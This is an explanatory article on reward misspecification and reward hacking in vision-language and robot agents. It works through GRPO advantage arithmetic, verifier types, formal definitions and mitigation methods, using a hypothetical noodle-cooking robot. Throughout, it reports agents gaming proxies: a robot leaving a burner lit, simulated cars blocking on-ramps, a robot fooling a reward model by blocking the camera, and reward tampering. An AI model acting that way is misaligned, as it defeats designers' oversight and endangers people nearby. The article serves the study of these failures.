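# Reward misspecification in vision-language model agents: proxy objectives and intended outcomes

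## What are vision-language agents, and where do their rewards come from?

Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI models that take images or video together with text and produce text. Developers built the early ones to caption pictures and answer questions about them, and now also use them to control computers and robots. A VLM agent uses such a model to choose actions over several steps, on a screen, in a simulation or in the physical world. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The number is a proxy reward, a computable stand-in for what the designers want. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and what the designers want, and it can lead an agent to score better while doing the job worse or less safely.

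Suppose a household robot is told to cook noodles and serve them. Its designers also want the stove off afterwards and want the robot to touch nobody on the way, but the instruction mentions neither. Recent safety benchmarks test explicitly for both. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 simulated household scenarios, and in its noodle task the condition "stove off" becomes active once the robot lights the burner. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses contact between two bodies as one of its tests for harm to people and pets, and counts an episode as harmful if harm occurred at any step, even if the robot stopped afterwards.

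### Models that control robots and computers

A VLM can control a robot without being modified if it is given motion tools. Chang and colleagues ran twelve VLMs this way. At each call, the model received one image each from the main and wrist cameras, the outcome of its previous actions and the gripper's position. It returned up to three commands, such as picking at a point in the image, rotating the gripper or refusing the task.

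Developers can also fine-tune the VLM to output robot actions directly, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) count Google's RT-2 as the first VLA. It expressed robot actions as text tokens, so it produced movements the same way it produced words. Most recent VLAs for handling objects predict a short chunk of future movements from the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own body. Chang and colleagues had to count near-total stillness as refusal because a VLA can't refuse a task in words.

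A computer-use agent operates software by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. The Qwen Team and Xlang Lab (2026), in *Qwen-CUA*, trained one that receives only screenshots and acts only through keyboard and mouse. It scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. People completed 72.36% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several frontier models now score above humans on the verified version. Longer tasks were still hard in August 2026. On OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, the larger Qwen-CUA-Max's score depended heavily on what the scorer accepted as done, since it fully completed 21.2% of the tasks but earned 53.3% when partial completion counted.

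### From a reward to a change in behaviour

The policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions; here it is the trained model. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. The reward is the score a rollout receives, either at each step or only at the end. The return is the sum of rewards over the whole rollout, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical reward for computer use as 1 on completion and 0 at every earlier step, in rollouts of 50 to 200 steps. Discounting already favors speed. With γ = 0.99, success at step 50 gives a return of 0.61 and success at step 60 gives 0.55, so a robot rewarded only for serving food gets a lower return if it first takes ten steps to switch off the stove.

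In each round of training, the training program draws a batch of tasks and has the current policy attempt each one. A verifier, which may be a rule, a program, a simulator or another model, gives each rollout its reward. The designers' wishes affect this loop only through the verifier. The training program compares each reward with a baseline to get the rollout's advantage. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The next round starts from the updated policy.

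Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a text-only mathematics model, takes its baseline from the rollouts themselves. The policy makes G attempts at the same prompt, and the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An older method, proximal policy optimisation, usually trains a second model of comparable size to estimate the baseline, which GRPO does not need. The full GRPO objective also limits the effect of large changes in a single update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

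The noodle robot makes four attempts, and each gets a reward of 1 if a bowl is on the table and 0 otherwise. If three attempts earn a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the food, turns the stove off, touches nobody | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| Serves the food, leaves the stove on | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
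| Serves the food, knocks a child's arm on the way | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| Waits for the child to move and runs out of time | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

The update gives the safe rollout and the two dangerous ones the same positive weight. The weight largest in magnitude is negative, and it goes to the rollout that waited for the child. If the reward had also required a cold stove and no contact, only the top rollout would have earned 1, with an advantage of +1.73, and the other three would have had −0.58 each.

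Under this formula, adding 5 to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by 10, leaves the advantages unchanged. If all attempts score alike, every advantage is zero, and the group's rewards make no attempt more or less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is then small. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. With rewards of 0 or 1, a single success among 64 has an advantage of √63, about 7.9, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds. So if a verifier wrongly passes one bad rollout and fails the other 63, training reinforces the bad rollout very strongly.

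The same calculation applies to agents that act over many steps. In *Qwen-CUA*, every token the model generates in a rollout shares one group-relative advantage. If the noodle robot were trained this way, it would get as much credit for walking away from a lit burner as for setting down the bowl.

### Where the number comes from

Every verifier scores a rollout using only part of it, and which part depends on the verifier. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, in which many different behaviours receive the same score.

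The cheapest checks are applied to text. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers rely on them because human evaluation costs too much at the scale of training. Answer matching compares the model's answer with a reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the answer. If someone asks the robot whether the stove is off, a correct "yes" earns 1 even if the robot guessed without looking at the stove. Format rules check only the layout, for instance whether a click command has the right syntax. They help make the output usable by other software, but a false answer in the right layout still earns the full format reward.

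Program-state checks measure what the agent did to its environment. The Qwen Team and Xlang Lab constructed about 40,000 tasks, each with an executable evaluator that checks the state of the software when the rollout ends. Any valid route to the goal earns credit, and the evaluator can award partial credit where that makes sense. For the facts it covers, this is probably the most dependable reward in use. However, it misses anything its author did not think to check, and a check of the final state also misses how the agent got there. Lu and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and wipes the stains afterwards, so the final state looks clean. Chang and colleagues address this by checking after every step, but their simulator does not model temperature, so they had to drop hazards such as burning clothes. State checks are also harder to apply outside software,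 since a real kitchen has no state file to read.

Robot developers have therefore turned to pretrained models as scorers. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods. One of the earliest uses image-text similarity. A model such as CLIP, which maps pictures and sentences into a common space, measures how close the camera image is to a description like "a bowl of noodles on the table". A single frame doesn't show the order of events, and a similarity score for the whole image averages away small changes, which may well include a burner being turned on or off.

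Preference models learn from comparisons in which a person or a VLM picks the better of two rollouts. The model learns a utility u for each rollout, commonly with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)). A utility gap of 2 means that A wins about 88% of the time. This method suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as how gently the robot sets down a bowl. But the formula uses only differences in utility, so no utility value marks a rollout as safe enough, and if both rollouts leave the stove on, one still wins the comparison. Wang and colleagues add that a single number merges many people's values, which differ and depend on context.

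A VLM judge receives the instruction with screenshots or video and returns a verdict or a grade. RoboReward, a model in the survey by Liang and colleagues, grades episodes from 1 to 5. Judges can cover almost any task that someone can describe, but they miss whatever the frames do not show, and a judge trained on labelled examples can reject only the kinds of failure those examples covered. Some designers try to gather more evidence. Hu and colleagues describe ProRe, in which the evaluator runs its own checks in the live environment, and ZeroGUI, which accepts a success only if the judge reports success on every repeated query.

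Progress estimators return a number during the rollout, often between 0 and 1, so that the agent gets feedback before the task ends. Many learn from labels based on elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a successful demonstration gets the label 0.5. These labels assume that progress grows with time. Liang and colleagues accept this assumption for successful demonstrations, where it holds, but a robot that drops the bowl at the last moment has used nearly all its time and achieved nothing. The labels also leave out any condition that does not change with progress on the task, such as the distance between the robot's arm and a child.

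### Why vision adds difficulty

A camera image or a screenshot shows only part of the state of the world. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, which separates the true state from the observation the agent receives. Hu and colleagues list application memory, files, databases and network state among the things a screenshot can miss. In a kitchen, a pot can hide the burner, or the robot's arm can hide a hand. Liang and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of real robots and found that over a third of the single camera views gave partial or insufficient evidence to judge the task. None of the 27 evaluators they tested had a way to report that the evidence was inadequate.

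Partial observation limits the agent as well as the verifier. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs act on the current images alone. If a robot lights a burner and then turns away, the burner is no longer in its input. Qwen-CUA keeps at most 20 screenshots and replaces older ones with placeholder text. If the verifier uses the same camera as the agent, a danger outside the picture affects neither the agent's choice nor its reward. A verifier that reads the true state from a simulator can detect the danger, but it may then reward or punish the agent for things the agent could not see.

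A text-only check also cannot confirm that an answer depends on the image, and models answer many visual questions correctly without one. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed, and sometimes described images that nobody had supplied. In *MMGist* (2026), five models given only the text of benchmark questions answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. The paper attributes this to wording that reveals the answer and to facts the models had already learned.

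Training data has the same flaw. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on Video-R1-260K, a training set of video questions, without showing it the videos. The model still answered 30.9% of the questions correctly. Some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses, but answer matching rewards lucky guesses too.

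## What counts as reward misspecification, and what counts as reward hacking?

Misspecification is a property of a reward, while hacking is something a policy does. A misspecified reward does no harm if it is wrong only about behaviour that no policy ever learns. Researchers have defined both ideas formally, and their definitions can classify the same agent differently. Three invented policies for the noodle robot illustrate these differences. The proxy return is the number of bowls the robot serves in an evening. The true return is the score its designers would give if they could see everything, including the burner and the people nearby.

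| Policy | Behaviour | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Stops whenever anyone enters the kitchen; always turns the stove off | 5 | 5 |
| Careful | Works around people; always turns the stove off | 8 | 9 |
| Rushed | Never waits, bumps into people, leaves the stove on | 10 | 2 |

### Ranking behaviour in the wrong order

Wang and colleagues write r\*(x, y) for the true value of an output y in a situation x, and r̃(x, y) for its proxy reward. They call a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order that r\* gives. From best to worst, the policies rank careful, cautious, rushed by true return, but rushed, careful, cautious by bowls served. The bowl count is therefore misspecified, though only the rushed policy is out of place, because careful beats cautious on both measures.

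The survey defines the proxy gap as Δ = r\* − r̃, which is 0 for the cautious policy, 1 for the careful one and −8 for the rushed one. A gap is harmless by itself. If the verifier added 5 to every score, all three gaps would change, but the policies would still rank in the same order.

A proxy can rank single outcomes correctly and still favour the wrong agent when results vary. Suppose the designers value a burnt kitchen at 0, cold noodles at 5 and hot noodles at 6, while the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 6. A robot that always serves cold noodles averages 5 in true value but only 1 in proxy reward. A robot that serves hot noodles half the time and burns the kitchen the other half averages 3 on both, so training on the proxy would favour this second robot.

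### Pairs of policies in opposite order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, avoid this problem by comparing the expected returns of whole policies. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. A tie on either side does not count. The careful and rushed policies form such a pair, since rushed wins by 10 to 8 on bowls and loses by 2 to 9 on true return. Cautious and rushed form another. If the robot could never learn the rushed policy, the same two rewards would be unhackable. Hackability therefore depends on what the agent could learn as well as on the reward.

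A reward can sometimes safely leave something out. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, omissions are safe when everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. A reward that counts bowls of noodles but ignores kitchen fires fails this test badly, because a fire matters more than a bowl.

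Even the safe omission stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else has proxy and true returns of 0.6. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5, so the robot with the higher proxy return has the lower true return.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to environments with finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning a region where any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the region. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, then they rank all the policies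 in the same order. So a proxy that is simpler than the true reward, because it ignores some of the true reward's distinctions between policies, is always hackable unless it gives every policy the same return.

The proof relies on returns being linear. Let F(s, a) be the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take action a in state s. Its return is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. In the space of these visit counts, policies with equal return lie on flat surfaces. If the surfaces for two rewards are not parallel, moving in some direction raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set leaves room to move in every direction. This can be avoided only if the surfaces are parallel and both returns rise in the same direction, in which case the two rewards rank policies identically. The same argument applies to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly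 deterministic, because those sets also contain open sets.

If a finite set of policies has visit counts that do not all lie on one line, then for any reward there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues stated this result for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition about the line. The condition is needed because return is linear in visit counts. Along a line, return increases in one direction, increases in the other or stays constant, so two rewards either rank the policies identically, rank them in opposite orders or include a trivial reward.

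It is less clear how far the theorem applies to VLM agents, because a network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible images and so cannot vary its behaviour independently in every state. The set of policies it can express therefore probably contains no open set. For infinite policy sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues found one example with an unhackable simplification and one where the same simplification fails. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee that a reward for a narrow task, such as serving noodles, is safe to maximise whatever else people care about, but it does not prove that every VLM agent has a hackable reward.

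Hackability also doesn't mean that hacking will happen. The definition is symmetric, so a proxy reward counts as hackable even if the only policy it misranks has a low proxy return and a high true return. Training on the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and suggest weighting each misranking by how likely training is to reach it.

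### Doing worse than a reference policy

If nearly every simplified reward is hackable, hackability cannot separate a reasonable proxy from a useless one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in behaviour they can already picture. They represent that behaviour with a reference policy, which they call the base policy. A reward P is a correlated proxy for the true reward R if

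r = E[ (P − mean of P)/σ_P × (R − mean of R)/σ_R ] > 0

where the average E, the means and the standard deviations σ all come from the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

One of their environments is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is for short commutes, and the proxy reward is for high average speed. In ordinary driving, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. But the cars trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. True return fell far below that of ordinary driving.

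Whether the noodle robot is reward hacking depends on which policy is the reference. The results below hold if the bowl count meets the correlation condition under each reference policy.

| Reference policy | True return to beat | Training ends at careful (9) | Training ends at rushed (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | No hacking | Hacking |
| Careful | 9 | No hacking | Hacking |
| Rushed | 2 | No hacking | No hacking |

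A robot that left the stove on before training and still does so afterwards is not reward hacking, even though a much better policy exists. Its reward would still count as misspecified under the definition used by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which compares the true return of the proxy's optimal policy with the best achievable true return. Here those returns are 2 and 9, and neither depends on what the robot did before training.

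The three pairs of returns cannot establish the correlation condition. Proxy and true return have a correlation of about −0.32 across the policies, but the definition concerns individual states and actions within the reference policy's behaviour. Checking the condition requires recording that behaviour and scoring it with both rewards. Even then, the correlation can be misleadingly strong if the data contains no example of the danger. A cautious robot never leaves the burner on, so the burner causes no variation in its true reward, and the bowl count may track the remaining variation very closely.

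### Staying near the reference, and what it costs

Since the correlation holds only where the reference policy goes, Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the trained policy for going elsewhere. They compare state-action distributions: μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time a policy spends taking action a in state s. They measure the difference with the χ² divergence, which is the average of μ_new/μ_ref − 1 over the states and actions that the new policy visits. It is 0 if the two distributions match and grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the reference rarely went. They prove that

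(gain in true return)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy return)/σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

for any policy that visits only states and actions the reference also visits. Both gains are relative to the reference.

Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy return has risen by 0.4 standard deviations. With χ² at 0.25, the penalty is 0.3 and true return must have risen by at least 0.125 standard deviations. With χ² at 1, the penalty is 0.6 and the bound is −0.25, so true return might have fallen despite the same proxy gain. Training therefore maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_P√(1 − r²) increases as the correlation weakens.

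The usual penalty in language-model training, including GRPO's, instead compares the probabilities of individual actions or tokens. For a chatbot that gives a single reply the two approaches are equivalent. For an agent that acts over many steps they are not, because small changes in each action can lead to very different states. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step, to save money, brought glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues measured these true returns there, in thousands:

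| Training | True return |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, χ² penalty on action probabilities | −74.8 |
| Proxy reward, χ² penalty on state-action distribution | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

These results are probably too favourable, because the experimenters chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true return. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this is impossible when the true reward is unknown. They train against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation r. This gave better worst-case returns, but the method still requires an estimate of r, and they know of no principled way to choose it. They also warn that planning for the worst reward can make a policy too cautious. Neither paper tested a VLM agent. The experiments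 covered traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small grid world and text-only language models.

A poor reference limits what the penalty can achieve. If the reference robot never turns the stove off, then turning it off has μ_ref = 0. The divergence becomes infinite for any policy that does so, and the penalty rules out behaviour the designers want. Even when the reference takes every action occasionally, the trained policy may not get far from it. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty prevented hacking, but the best penalised policy only raised the true return from the reference's −12.26 to −10.24. This was about a fifth of the improvement from training on the true reward, which reached −2.65.

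Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare the proxy-trained policy with the reference policy instead of keeping it close to the reference. Their method collects preferences between rollouts from the two policies and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy, mostly by lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour. For the noodle robot, a person would prefer a cautious evening's work to a rushed one, and the correction would lower the reward for leaving a burner lit. In the traffic, pandemic, insulin and grid-world tests, the corrected rewards produced better policies than methods that stayed near a weak reference did. The approach still matched or beat the other methods when the reference was a randomly initialised policy. However, a program generated the preferences from the true reward, so the experiments avoided the expense of human judgement and many of the errors people make.

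### Failures that resemble reward hacking

Random noise in a reward slows training without necessarily changing what the agent learns. Suppose glare makes a VLM judge misread the burner light and reverse its verdict in a random tenth of videos. If verdicts are reversed with probability p, a policy with a true success rate s has an expected reward of p + (1 − 2p)s. Success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 then give expected rewards of 0.82 and 0.5, and the better policy still has the higher expected reward for any p below 0.5. But if the robot can influence the errors, it can learn to hack the reward. For example, if the judge passes every video in which steam hides the light, the robot can learn to make steam.

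*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) separates disagreement among annotators from the difference between proxy and true reward, but assumes that a large difference comes with high uncertainty. That assumption fails when every annotator watches the same blocked camera view, because they may all agree on a wrong judgment.

A robot that cannot do a task usually gets a low proxy return as well as a low true return. For example, its camera's resolution may be too low to show which knob controls which burner, so it turns the wrong knob. A verifier that reads the stove's real state then correctly gives it 0. Changing the reward would not help this robot, but a sharper camera might.

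In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct throughout training and the agent is competent, but the agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in the training environments. Suppose every stove in training has a red light that shows when the burner is on, and the verifier reads the burner's true state. The robot learns to turn knobs until it sees no red. In a kitchen whose stove has no light, it leaves the burner on. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms for reward hacking or closely related problems, and Singha uses it as a synonym for reward hacking. Distinguishing the two is useful because their remedies differ. In this example, the reward needs no correction, but the robot needs to train in more varied kitchens.

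Reward tampering means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for instance by turning the verifier's camera towards a photograph of a served meal. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They also mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but fooled the reward model by moving between the object and the camera. That robot exploited the camera's viewpoint without altering the camera. They consider the boundary between tampering and other reward hacking imprecise, since a reward could in principle penalise tampering if the state includes the effects of tampering.

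### Does limited evaluation make hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further than the definitions above and argue that any optimised agent will neglect what its evaluation does not cover. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure. Their theorem starts from four axioms: the quality of the work has N ≥ 2 dimensions, the evaluation reduces these to K < N, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its effort is limited.

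The proof also needs an assumption about how the agent responds. The agent divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the N qualities, where more effort on a quality brings diminishing returns. If designers give quality i the weight wᵢ and the reward gives it rᵢ, the agent's weight is

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured quality

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour. From this, Wang and Huang derive that the agent puts no more effort into any unmeasured quality than the ideal allocation would, and that the designers end up with less total value.

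Suppose the noodle robot divides 10 units of effort between serving, which is measured, and safety, which is not. Assume that quality is the square root of effort, all the weights are 1 and λ is 0.5. The designers would ideally have it spend 5 units on each, for a total value of 4.47. The robot's weights are 1 for serving and 0.5 for safety, so it spends 8 units on serving and 2 on safety, for a total value of 4.24. That is only about 5% below the ideal, even though safety effort has fallen by more than half. The theorem proves that there is a loss but doesn't show how large it is.

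The axioms alone do not support the conclusion. A reward that computed the designers' total value exactly would be a single number, so K would be 1 and the second axiom would hold, yet an agent maximising it would choose the ideal allocation. A single score does discard most of the information about quality, as Wang and Huang object, but an agent needs only the correct order of its options, which a single number can provide. The agent neglects unmeasured qualities because the added assumption gives them a lower weight from the start. The strict loss can also disappear when some qualities get no effort. If effort on serving adds so much value that even the ideal allocation puts all effort there, the agent chooses the same allocation and no value is lost.

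The theorem also sets a demanding standard by measuring the agent against the ideal allocation, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues measure it against a reference policy. A robot whose true return rose from 5 to 8.9 would still fall short of an ideal of 9, but few people would say it had hacked its reward. The model supports the conditional claim that safety will get too little effort if it takes effort away from measured work and training shifts the agent's priorities towards that work.

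Wang and Huang also consider agents with many tools, such as computer-use agents, and assume that quality depends on pairs of tools as well as on single ones. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions of quality and 20 tools give at least 210. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of these dimensions it covers shrinks towards zero. The counting is sound, but the claim that distortion grows with the uncovered share does not follow from the earlier theorem, and most of the uncovered pairs could be unimportant. Wang and Huang propose testing the claim directly by giving the same model progressively more tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation does not score, but they have not run this test.

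## How can an easier reward signal displace a safety goal?

A reward can lead a robot to neglect safety in four ways, three of which can occur even when the designers include safety in the reward. The reward may omit safety, give it too little weight, or measure it badly, for instance through a camera that cannot see the burner. Or the robot may learn the easy part of the job first and stop trying alternatives before it has found a safe way to finish.

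### The reward omits safety

In Wang and Huang's model, which builds on a 1991 economic analysis by Holmström and Milgrom, the loss from neglecting unmeasured qualities can be small. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) identify conditions under which the loss has no limit and people end up worse off than before the agent started.

In their model, the world has L attributes. People's true utility U rises with every attribute, but the proxy reward depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. The attributes draw on shared, limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increases with each attribute. Once the resources are fully used, the robot can therefore raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The robot moves from one possible state to the next and raises the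 proxy reward towards the highest value it can reach.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above that bound, the robot could earn more reward by lowering it a little and using the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention caps the sum of their squares at 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and the system shifts attention evenly towards revenue and engagement. True utility first rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes equal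 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 and the others at 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. Because both measures rise at first, anyone who checked only the early results would have concluded that the proxy worked.

The fall stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity below zero would make its square grow again and free no attention. Loss can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can fall very far and keeps freeing resources as it falls. The main theorem gives the necessary and sufficient condition for optimisation of any incomplete proxy to bring utility down to any given level or below, provided the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must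 lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually produce this condition, because each further unit of revenue then adds less utility and requires giving up more of something else.

In the kitchen, the shared resource is mostly time, and the robot saves some by leaving the burner on. Burning the curtains saves no more time, so the model does not imply that the robot would do it deliberately. If the safest way to carry a pan is also the fastest, omitting safety from the reward does no harm in that case. The theorem therefore matters for safety measures that use some of the shared resource, as many do.

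A small difference in visible reward can be enough to displace a safety goal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small grid environments in which the agent receives a visible reward while a hidden score records what the designers want. In one of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and a box blocks the direct route. Pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, lowers only the hidden score, by 10 points. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) lists the payoffs. The direct route earns 45 visible and 35 hidden points, and a detour that leaves the box movable earns 43 of each. The direct route is therefore optimal for an agent that maximizes visible reward, because it saves two steps.

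Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then also a gain in true utility, but the robot must protect a large set of things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to revise the proxy as the world changes. Revision fails if the robot may destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, because the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Revision works if the robot wastes nothing, the proxy always contains the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds the most utility, and people update the proxy before the robot has moved far. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in their model.

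### The reward gives safety too little weight

Suppose the designers add safety to the noodle robot's reward, so that it earns 1 for serving the food and another 0.2 if it harms nobody and leaves the stove off. In a group of four attempts, two serve the food unsafely and earn 1.0 each, and two stay safe but don't serve the food and earn 0.2 each. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so GRPO gives each unsafe attempt an advantage of +1 and each safe one −1.

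Any safety weight from 0 up to just below 1 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. At exactly 1, all four attempts receive the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. Above 1, the advantages change sign and training favours standing still. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *GDPO*: in a group of two, total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as 0 and 2.

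If a fifth attempt is a safe completion, meaning it finishes the task without violating any stated safety constraint, it earns 1.2. The mean then rises to 0.72 and the standard deviation becomes about 0.43.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage in group of four | Advantage in group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe completion (two attempts) | 1.0 | +1.00 | +0.65 |
| Safe but unfinished (two attempts) | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.21 |
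| Safe completion (one attempt) | 1.2 | – | +1.11 |

Training now favours the safe completion most, but it still reinforces unsafe completion because a reward of 1.0 is above the group mean. In this group, unsafe completion would have a negative advantage only if the safety weight exceeded two thirds. Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. This preserves more information about the weights, but with a safety weight of 0.2, unsafe completions would still have an advantage of about +0.57 before a final rescaling.

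The safety component has no influence on training if every attempt gets the same safety score. Suppose the verifier passes all four original attempts as safe, so the logged safety reward is perfect. Their total rewards become 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for what happens to each part of a combined reward. After a small update of size η,

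change in average safety ≈ η × Cov(safety score, total reward)

so safety improves if attempts with a higher total tend to be safer, and declines if they tend to be less safe. If each group above represents everything the robot currently does, the covariance is −0.2 in the group of four and −0.112 in the group of five. Average safety falls in both cases, even though safety is in the reward and the larger group contains an ideal attempt.

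The sign of the covariance can change during training. Once the robot always finishes, a group might contain two unsafe completions and one safe one, with rewards of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The advantages are then −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so the covariance is positive. A safety weight of 0.2 is then enough to favor safe completions, provided the robot still produces some after the earlier training.

Reducing the weight of the competing goal does not fully solve the problem either. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) considers training that combines the separate advantages of a primary and an auxiliary goal as A_primary + αA_auxiliary. If the two advantages have opposite signs and α|A_auxiliary| is larger than |A_primary|, the auxiliary goal determines whether training encourages the attempt. Suppose safety is primary,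 α is 0.5 and half of ten attempts are unsafe, so an unsafe attempt has a safety advantage of −1. If one unsafe attempt is the only one to finish, its task advantage is +3 and the total is −1 + 1.5 = +0.5. Training then encourages the unsafe attempt even though safety has twice the weight, because finishing is rare in that group and therefore produces a large task advantage.

Their alternative shrinks the primary advantage when the goals conflict but never reverses it:

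A = A_primary × [1 − tanh(α|A_auxiliary| / |A_primary|)]

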